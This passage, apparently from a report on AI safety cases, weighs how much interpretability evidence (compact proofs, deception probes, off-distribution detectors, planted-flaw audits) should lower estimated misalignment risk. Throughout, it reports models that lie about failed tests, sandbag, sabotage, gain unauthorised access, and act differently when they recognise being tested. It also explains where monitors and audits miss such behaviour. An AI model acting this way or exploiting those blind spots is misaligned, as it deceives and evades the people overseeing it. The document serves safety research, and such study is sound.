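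The third proof is shorter still but guarantees less, because a proof has to assume that whatever a simplification leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. Circuit researchers usually make the milder assumption of average values, which made the explanation of GPT-2's name circuit look better than it was on altered sentences. A proof can't overstate an explanation's quality in this way. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation tended to guarantee more, so the strength of the guarantee can be used to measure how good an explanation is.

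Assuming the worst case can greatly weaken a proof's guarantee. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another subtracts *y*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10. Together they always contribute 0. A proof that examines each part separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduced one mismatch of this sort, which raised the third proof's guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. For a similar proof with a cruder bound on one component, the guaranteed accuracy was below 0.001%.

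The results for longer sequences are the best evidence for giving interpretability credit in safety cases. With 20 numbers instead of four, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The second kind of proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Understanding the mechanism therefore justified a definite claim about a set of inputs too large to test in full.

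### Why a guaranteed average still depends on the inputs

Even a compact proof covers only a given distribution of data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a worst-case bound on a model's performance over that distribution. "Worst-case" applies to the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, but the performance is still an average over inputs. A guarantee of 95.31% on 16.8 million sequences allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers. If users mostly sent those sequences, the network's accuracy could be far below 95%.

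Gross and colleagues' proofs divide the inputs into regions and bound the network's performance in each, so anyone can recalculate the average for a different mix of valid inputs. If the network is always right in a region, it stays right there however often those inputs occur. The proofs therefore deal with the part of the problem that comes from changes in input frequency, which a single held-out score can't do.

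But "valid inputs" must be defined precisely. For this network, they are the whole numbers from 0 to 63. For a language model, they could be all strings of tokens up to some length. Almost all of those strings are gibberish, so an average over them would not show how the model behaves on customers' work.

An average can also hide the rare failure that a safety case most needs to exclude. Agent B lies on exactly one of its 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible inputs, so a proof that an agent is right on at least 99.9999% of its inputs would hold for B. To exclude B, the proof would have to allow no exceptions or show that a lie in the region where B fails couldn't do much harm.

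### Larger models and estimates in place of proofs

Later work has applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on algebraic operations, a family of tasks that includes the addition modulo 113 studied by Nanda and colleagues. The paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier ones, which, according to the paper, did not fully account for the networks' behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits.

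People had to write each compact proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before it) + (new error from that layer)

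Here *K* is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 for each of twelve layers and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound grows to about 41, even if the real error stays tiny. In the paper's experiments on small language models that write simple stories, the bounds were informative for individual feed-forward layers but not for a whole model.

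Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The paper therefore reports on crosscoders trained to avoid such overlaps. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, one of these crosscoders retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Reducing overlap may help shorten future proofs, but according to the paper, the method isn't yet practical for large models. The stated goal is also to prove that a model does well on its training data, so even complete success would give a reviewer no guarantee about other distributions.

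Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one. They cite work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the "presumption of independence", which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the compact-proofs project, has long been interested in this approach. If a model has 100 small errors, each equal to +1 or −1, they add up to 100 in the worst case, but their total is typically around 10 if they are independent. In a network with many layers, assuming independence could therefore give a useful estimate where the worst-case bound is too loose to be informative.

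Such an estimate might also reveal dangers that sampling misses, such as Agent B's rare lies. If someone calculated the chance of a lie from B's weights, assuming that the twenty features and the test result were independent and each present half the time, they would get one in 2.1 million. This is correct for that mix of jobs, and because it is above zero, it would at least show that the agent can lie.

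But the estimate is only as reliable as the presumption behind it. If the twenty features usually occur together in customers' jobs, one in 2.1 million is far too low. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together even though separate teams wrote them and nobody designed them to. A model that training has pushed towards concealment might contain connections that are even harder to notice. A heuristic estimate can therefore inform a safety case, but it is weaker evidence than a proof.

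### What would the proof have to say?

The comparison with software fails most seriously over specifications. An engineer who tests a program or proves it correct checks it against a statement of what it should do. For the small transformer, that statement is "output the largest number". Gross and colleagues note that their method can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but nobody has a formal specification of honesty. It would have to define what a model believes, and when a false statement is a lie rather than a mistake or part of a story.

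A specification doesn't guarantee safety in ordinary software either. The supplier of Ariane 5's inertial reference system followed its specification, which required the computer to shut down. The seL4 project warns that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel. But engineers can at least inspect and correct these specifications. Without a specification, there is no defined property of a language model to prove, and someone has to judge whether each test output is correct.

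Some parts of honesty can be specified exactly. The coding company could require that the agent never report a failed test as passed, and enforce this with a short script that reruns the original tests out of the agent's reach and compares the results with the report. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs of this kind, which surround an AI component with simpler guards that engineers can understand and check. In the strictest version of their approach, a safety case gives the AI component no credit. They accept that a guard sometimes needs machine learning itself, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road, and would protect that guard with simpler ones.

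A deception probe used as a guard needs protecting too, because it is itself a product of machine learning. The script makes the probe largely unnecessary for catching false reports about failed tests, which are also the lies that the company can label most reliably. The probe would be more useful for a claim such as "I checked the code carefully for security problems", which no script can verify. For such claims, the company has no exact specification and no dependable oracle, so it can neither prove that the probe works nor count with much confidence the reports that the probe judged correctly.

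## Whether deployment can be kept within the validated range

A probe that nobody can prove correct may still be good enough if the agent only gets jobs like those in the probe's test set. The company would then need to claim only what the held-out result supports. It could try to ensure this by limiting the jobs it accepts, as makers of self-driving vehicles already do, turning away any that look unfamiliar, and leaving the model unchanged.

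### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International, covers weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, without snow. When the vehicle is about to leave its domain, it hands control to a human driver or, if it has none, stops safely. The safety case has to cover only the conditions inside the domain.

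This works because engineers know which conditions affect cameras and brakes, and the vehicle can measure most of them. The coding company could write a similar list, limiting the agent to Java or Python, one repository at a time, under 100,000 lines, with automated tests. A script could check every item. But nobody knows whether these conditions are related to when the agent lies or when the probe misses a lie. Such a list can fail badly for Agent B. Each of its twenty features appears in half of the test jobs, so a job that has all twenty is within every limit the company could set on individual features.

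A general-purpose model is even harder to confine because it takes language as input. A request that meets every stated limit can include a web page or code comment that introduces another subject, and the model processes all of it. Customers also buy such a model partly for uses that nobody listed.

Developers have found it easier to restrict who uses a model than what it encounters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. These restrictions help against misuse, but they don't limit either product to contexts in which researchers have studied the model's internals. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small set of outside customers, so it could leave external use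 out of its April risk assessment. Inside the company, however, the model worked on research, training and security, and had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic assessed.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

If the company can't describe the edge of the validated range in words, it can look for it in the activations. An off-distribution detector stores the activations from the validation reports and measures how far each new report lies from that cloud. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*:

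*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the new activation, *μ* is the average over the validation reports, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Dividing by Σ, in effect, measures distance in standard deviations and increases it for unusual combinations of values.

Take a model with only two activations, *a* and *b*. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

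*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

A report with activations (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, and one with (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Taken separately, the activations are equally ordinary in both reports, but the second combination breaks the usual pattern. If the activations follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of familiar reports. At that threshold, the detector would accept the first report and stop the second.

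Such a detector would do well against Agent B. The activation *h* is 0 in every validation job, so its variance is zero and the first job in which it becomes 1 is infinitely far from the cloud. In practice, engineers add a small constant to the variances to make the formula work, which makes the distance very large instead of infinite. A probe couldn't learn to look for *h* without an example of it, but the detector doesn't need one.

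This is harder with a real model. Suppose the agent has 8,000 activations per token and the company stores one token from each of its 2,000 reports. The cloud then extends in at most 1,999 directions, and at least 6,001 others look the same as *h* to the detector. Without the added constant, the detector would stop almost every new job, but adding it means the company has to decide how much an unseen direction should count, with no examples to guide the choice. Distance also doesn't directly measure danger. A new programming language might move the activations a long way without affecting honesty, while a motive to lie might move them only along directions that already vary a lot.

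The safety case then also depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose 10% of customers' jobs are unfamiliar, and the detector turns away 80% of those and 1% of the rest. About 2.2% of the accepted jobs are then unfamiliar. Suppose also that the probe catches 95% of lies in familiar jobs and 40% in unfamiliar ones. If lies are equally common in both, the probe catches 93.8% of the lies in accepted jobs, compared with 89.5% without the detector.

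But an agent may well lie more in unfamiliar jobs. If it lies in one of every 1,000 familiar jobs and one of every 20 unfamiliar ones, the 2.2% of accepted jobs that are unfamiliar account for more than half of the lies, and the probe catches only about 66% of all lies in accepted jobs. That is more than the 48% it would catch without the detector, but far below the 95% in the safety case. The company would also have turned away 8.9% of its jobs.

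The 80% figure has the same weakness as the probe's 95%. The company can measure it only on kinds of unfamiliar jobs that somebody thought of, such as jobs in Rust or Go, and a detector that recognises those may miss other kinds. The detector reduces the number of unfamiliar jobs that reach the probe, but the company still can't assume that the jobs it accepts are safe to treat as familiar.

### A difference the model itself can notice

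Even if the company matched its tests to real jobs in subject, language and length, a model might still be able to tell that they were tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have based most of these judgements on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

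Evaluation awareness is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. If it does, the developer has tested the model under a condition that is absent in real use. This affects interpretability as well as behavioural tests, because a researcher who studies a model during a recognisable test sees the activations it produces when it detects a test.

A reviewer can't assume that a model behaves worse in deployment than in tests. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes two opposite findings. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. Google DeepMind researchers later found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

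Successive versions of one model can also differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A finding on Fable 5.1 that recognising a test hardly mattered would not have held for the next release.

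### How often Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this with an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser describes an activation, a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the team found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

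Anthropic applied the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's responses in its automated behavioural audits, in which another model plays out scenarios that might provoke misbehaviour. It first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

- Of single turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.
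- Of conversation branches, meaning everything the model sees as one conversation, 28.7% showed some unspoken awareness.
- Of full investigations, which can contain several branches, a majority showed some, though this may partly reflect later "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports about 29% of transcripts, which matches the count by branches. That count is probably the most useful of the three for a safety case, because a suspicion formed in one turn can affect the rest of the conversation.

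As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its staff's real coding work. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, a far lower rate than in the audits, although Anthropic notes that real work with higher stakes might arouse more suspicion. In the audits, awareness was especially common in scenarios about the model's own shutdown, high-stakes autonomy, and discovering unethical or dangerous information. A reviewer worried about loss of control would care most about these scenarios. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on the others.

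The problem has persisted in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized", and found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The most recent figures appear in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic reported that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three recent predecessors. This criterion is stricter than the one behind the 29%, so the difference between 29% and 43% doesn't measure a rise. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

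Other companies' models also show evaluation awareness. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR in its reasoning while Apollo was testing it.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic tries to estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and rerunning the audits. For Mythos Preview, it generated pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether an agent recognises that it is being tested. It then subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other to get a direction. It made three such directions, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved, and pushed the model's activations the opposite way as the model worked.

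The steering vector was a tenth of the typical size of an activation, about as large as Anthropic could make it without frequently garbling the output. For comparison, Anthropic also steered with unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

With the test-related directions suppressed, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

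These results are reassuring only if the suppression made the model act as it would in real use, and Anthropic's checks don't establish that. Anthropic ran the checks within the audits, where they show that the method has an effect beyond that of steering in a random direction. Its description of the method reports no comparison between the steered model and the same model in real use. Applying the directions to long audits also assumes that they transfer from the short written prompts they came from, as with any probe.

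In the same system card, Anthropic also reports that a probe for evaluation awareness, built from similar pairs of prompts, was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's judgements. The two methods may therefore detect different things, and suppressing what one detects could leave what the other detects in place.

Steering can also work in unexpected ways, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show what the steering did to the model's beliefs. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Turning down a feature for unsafe code stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching. Turning the same feature up moderately also reduced the search, but because the model recognised the action as unsafe and refused.

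For a better check, a developer could take tasks where it already knows how the model behaves, add an obvious sign that they are tests, and apply the suppression. If the method works, behaviour should return to what it was without the sign. On peralice's task, Fable 5.2's cheating rate should rise from 7% back to about 34%. This check wouldn't cover tests the model recognises by subtler signs, and peralice's task is artificial, but it would at least measure whether the method undoes a known effect.

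Until somebody does this, the experiment is better at raising concern than removing it. A sharp rise in misbehaviour discredits the original score, as it did for Sonnet 4.5. If little changes, either the model is consistent or the suppression failed. Disagreement on this point already affects how people interpret real incidents. After Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber test, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

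### Starting again after each change to the model

The suppression experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview and a slightly different set of scenarios from the main audits. The card therefore supports a claim about the released model only if later training did not change the relevant parts of the model.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that an interpretability result validated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, might not hold afterwards. When the team tried to explain how post-training had changed the model's misbehaviour, it found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during this stage. It found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in how active the feature was. So even if a feature is just as active as before, a developer may not know whether steering it would have the same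 result. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained a change in behaviour better than studying the features did.

Some probes lose accuracy during further training, while others stay accurate on a successor model. A reviewer can't tell in advance which will happen, so the sensible default is to repeat the test for every version the company releases. This takes the coding company little effort, because it can run the same 2,000 reports through the new agent and score them again. It can also measure how far the distribution of activations has moved before refitting the off-distribution detector to the new distribution. But the old reports contain the old kinds of lies, so a good score shows only that the probe can still detect those.

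Repeating an open-ended investigation takes far more work. A developer that spends several person-weeks on one version can't do so for every small update, and will want to carry some results over. In February, Anthropic set out conditions for doing this with behavioural evidence. It applied evidence from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on the grounds that their training was similar, their capabilities weren't dramatically different, and the earlier model had been widely used without significant warning signs. It added that poisoned training data could change a model's alignment even if all these conditions held. Carrying over an interpretability result also requires, at least, a quick check that the same features or directions serve the same function in the new version.

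### Testing on real traffic

The company may do better to update the validated range as the agent's use changes than to restrict its use to an old range. Williams and colleagues did this for ordinary behavioural tests at OpenAI. They took real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

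The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, while tests built from prompts known to cause trouble did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was for a small deception in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

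For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least between successive versions of one chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a model that can suddenly do new kinds of things.

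Replayed conversations also largely avoid evaluation awareness. A copy of GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.12% of the replays, almost the same rate as for real traffic.

An agent is harder to replay because it runs commands and changes files. For OpenAI's coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code from the right date and records of past commands. A judge model, asked to pick the real session out of a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. Without the code and records, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

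Williams and colleagues looked for misbehaviour in what the model wrote, but the same replays would also produce activations. Before any customer relies on the new agent, the coding company could replay last month's jobs with customers' permission, run the probe on the resulting reports and check a sample against the test logs. It could also fit its off-distribution detector to the replays.

Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The company also can't replay uses that customers haven't thought of yet.

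Staged release helps with new uses, because each stage supplies traffic for testing before the next. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, and less on tests before release. But this works only if the early stages resemble the later ones, and a developer's own staff are unlikely to use a model as the public does.

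The first stage isn't always the safest, either. Anthropic released Mythos Preview internally before giving it to outside customers. Yet several of the dangers in its April assessment, such as a model undermining safety research or poisoning future models' training data, could happen most easily inside an AI company. For those dangers, the internal stage is already the high-stakes deployment, so the developer needs its evidence before it begins.

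The coding company has an easier task. It could start with a few customers who use Java and share their logs, have a human check every report at first, and add a new language only after replaying and sampling jobs in it. It would rerun the probe's tests on each new version of the agent before letting that version work unsupervised. The validated range would then expand as the business grew, though always with a short lag.

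## How to size and state the credit in a safety case

Even if a developer keeps its validated range up to date, someone must still decide how far a clean result should lower the estimated risk. Bayes' rule gives the reduction from three numbers: the estimated chance of misalignment before the inspection, the inspection's sensitivity (the share of real problems it catches) and its false-alarm rate. The developer can set the first by judgement and say so, but it has to measure the other two. So far, researchers have measured them almost entirely on flaws they planted themselves.

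### What a clean inspection does to a 5% risk

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, split equally between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. An interpretability inspection catches 90% of the pervasive kind and 10% of the context-dependent kind, and never raises a false alarm. If 10,000 such models went through the inspection, the results would be:

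| Type of model | Before inspection | Caught | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasively misaligned | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Misaligned in some contexts | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Not misaligned | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |

Of the 9,750 models that pass, 250 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the risk from 5% to about 2.6%. A reviewer who applied the 90% to both kinds would expect only 50 misaligned models among 9,550, or about 0.5%, and would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about five. If the safety case sets its limit at 1%, this mistake would be enough to get the model deployed.

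The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a clean result = odds before × average miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

The inspection misses 10% of pervasive misalignment and 90% of context-dependent misalignment, an average of 50%, so the odds of misalignment fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 38, or a probability of about 2.6%. Nine-tenths of the remaining risk is context-dependent. Making the inspection perfect for pervasive goals would therefore lower the probability only to 2.3%, while raising its sensitivity to context-dependent misalignment from 10% to 30% would lower it to 2.1%.

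The split affects the remaining risk even more than the sensitivities do. A clean result would leave a risk of 0.9% if nine-tenths of the original 5% were pervasive, as someone who agrees with Cotton-Barratt might assume, but 4.1% if only a tenth were. The inspection can't show which split is right, so a careful developer would report the result for both.

Anthropic's April risk update gives some support for using two sensitivities. It treats misalignment as a spectrum and suggests, as a rough measure, the fraction of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation. The larger the fraction, the more likely an audit is to come across one of those inputs. But the update also gives a reason to doubt that sensitivity to pervasive goals is as high as 90%. A goal that is active on nearly all inputs will have been active during training, which tends to penalise overt misbehaviour. If the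 goal survived, the model is more likely to pursue it carefully and covertly, whereas it may act quite openly on a goal that training never touched once somebody finds the right input.

False alarms weaken a clean result too. If the inspection wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, a clean result would leave a risk of 3.2% instead of 2.6%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the risk would stay at 5%, because harmless and misaligned models would pass equally often.

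### How many caught flaws support a sensitivity

The arithmetic for planted flaws is the same as for clean test reports. An inspection with true sensitivity *s* finds all of *n* flaws with probability *s*ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% lower bound:

*s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Four catches in four tries give a lower bound of only 47%. An inspection would need 29 catches in 29 tries to support the 90% in the example. To support 95%, it would need 59 in 59, or 92 in 93 if it missed one.

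A developer could fairly object that the lower bound is too conservative. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes gives an average sensitivity of 5/6, or 83%, after four catches in four. With that figure for pervasive goals and 10% for the rest, a clean result lowers the 5% risk to 2.7%. With the lower bound of 47%, it lowers the risk to 3.6%. The average is the right input for Bayes' rule if one had no prior opinion about the method. The lower bound guards against luck in a short series of trials, which is a sensible precaution when the developer chose the trials. The gap between 2.7% and 3.6% is the part of the credit that depends on choosing between the average and the lower bound instead of on the four results.

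Both calculations assume that the planted flaws are independent draws from the flaws that might occur in a real model. If the four models came from one recipe with small variations, testing them is closer to a single trial, and one catch in one try gives a lower bound of 5%. Even 59 catches in 59 tries would apply only to flaws like those tested.

### Looking for one hidden goal

The most-used test began in 2025, when Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal why. An auditor passes the test by discovering that the model is exploiting known errors in its graders.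 *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original test found the hidden goal.

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave it to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic notes that it also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may not represent how the agent would do elsewhere. These win rates therefore measure the inspection's sensitivity only in-distribution.

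The interpretability tools in that experiment had a similar weakness. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the invented study. An auditor of a production model wouldn't know which documents to include.

Natural language autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's activation verbaliser, partly overcome this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a copy of the model under investigation and trained one on generic text only, as an auditor of a production model could. Agents that used it found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate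 in a recipe, ran the verbaliser over the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

This is evidence that an internal method can find a planted goal without having seen the data that planted it. But the result depended on the layer chosen. A verbaliser trained at a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though it often mentioned particular biases. The team chose the earlier layer because previous work had located the relevant feature there, and nobody could make that choice in advance for an unknown goal.

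The method can also mislead because the verbaliser's descriptions sometimes include made-up details of the text. Researchers can check those details against the original, but they can't check a description of a motive in the same way. Themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, are more reliable than single details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and recommends reading the results cautiously.

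A goal that drives dozens of odd behaviours is fairly pervasive, so these results apply to the half of the risk for which the worked example assumed a 90% detection rate. If an inspection caught 15% of such goals and nothing else, a clean result would lower a 5% risk of a pervasive goal only to 4.3%. This probably understates the value of a real inspection. The agent wins the game only if it finds the underlying motive, whereas a developer could stop a release over strange behaviour that nobody could explain. Human investigators with several weeks may also do much better than one run of an agent, but nothing here supports a 90% detection rate.

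### Other exercises with planted flaws

Anthropic's February report cites further exercises as evidence that its audits catch at least the large majority of the behaviours studied. In one, the automated audit found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that researchers had made subtly misaligned with realistic variants of the company's own training process. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, enough to trigger a major investigation. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models. The automated audit rated each misaligned version below its comparison model, but a reviewer of a new production model has no comparison model.

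In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor given two hours identified all five models correctly. This is encouraging, especially since the saboteurs took few openly destructive actions in some ordinary coding tests. But the researchers had not trained them to conceal the sabotage, and two even stated their intentions in some transcripts. The agent's summary still pointed to only one of the three. Averaging had hidden the incriminating transcripts, and the human found them by reading those with the highest scores.

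*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the hardest exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team trained some models to sandbag by underperforming on certain tests unless a password appeared, along with benign models that had distracting habits. Another team had 160 working hours, about four weeks for one person, to tell them apart without training them further. It classified one of five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models. A deception probe correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but habits such as double negatives also set it off. In a later phase, when the team could train the models, it classified two of five correctly.

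Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates. The counts from all these exercises are similarly small:

| Exercise | Found | 95% lower bound | Harmless models under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, one hidden goal | 3 of 4 teams | 25% | None included |
| Automated audit, ten behaviours | 7 of 10 | 39% | Not counted |
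| Four realistic training variants | 4 of 4 | 47% | 4 of 4, to a lesser degree |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 37% | 0 of 2 |
| Sandbagging, without further training | 1 of 2 | 3% | 3 of 3 |

The bound for the human teams covers how many teams would find that one goal and doesn't extend to other goals. Clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. One can't simply add the rows together, because the exercises used different models, tools and definitions of success. Most of the exercises also tested a whole audit, so a developer who wants credit for the interpretability work has to show what it added to the rest of the audit.

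Sheshadri and colleagues measured that contribution. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An investigating agent then tried to name each model's behaviour, with 16 attempts for each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target to continue. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

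Two of the behaviours show why 10% for context-dependent misalignment is only a placeholder. One group of models gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped the agent discover this. Another group was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version of that model, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, and adding sparse autoencoder features raised this to 8 of 16. The features came from 50 generic prompts, so a behaviour limited to some contexts had left traces in others. This is evidence that an inspection can sometimes find a goal outside the situations that activate it. However, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are easy to read, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely might be harder to find.

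Real incidents can also reveal what a search missed. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic describes scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests. The scan found three cases but left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth case among them in August, while collecting material for METR. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the company did not know of it when it assessed the released model in February. Three of four is as weak an estimate of sensitivity as the other small counts, but the miss shows that a search can fail because of which transcripts it covers.

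### Why a second method may add little

Inspection methods, like separately written programs, can fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each of three methods catches 60% of all flaws. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.4³, or 6.4%. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are easy, and each method catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and each method catches 25%. Each method still catches 60% overall. But even if they fail independently within each half, together they miss about 21%, more than three times as many.

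Nearly all the remaining flaws are hard ones, so a fourth method that also catches 60% of flaws in general would catch only about 25% of those left. A developer who multiplied the four methods' general miss rates together would claim far too much credit, and the error would grow with every method added.

The results of Sheshadri and colleagues fit this pattern. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest class of models but only 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest class, nine of twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confession. If pressure to conceal a flaw makes it hard to find with every tool, adding tools helps least in the case that worries safety researchers most.

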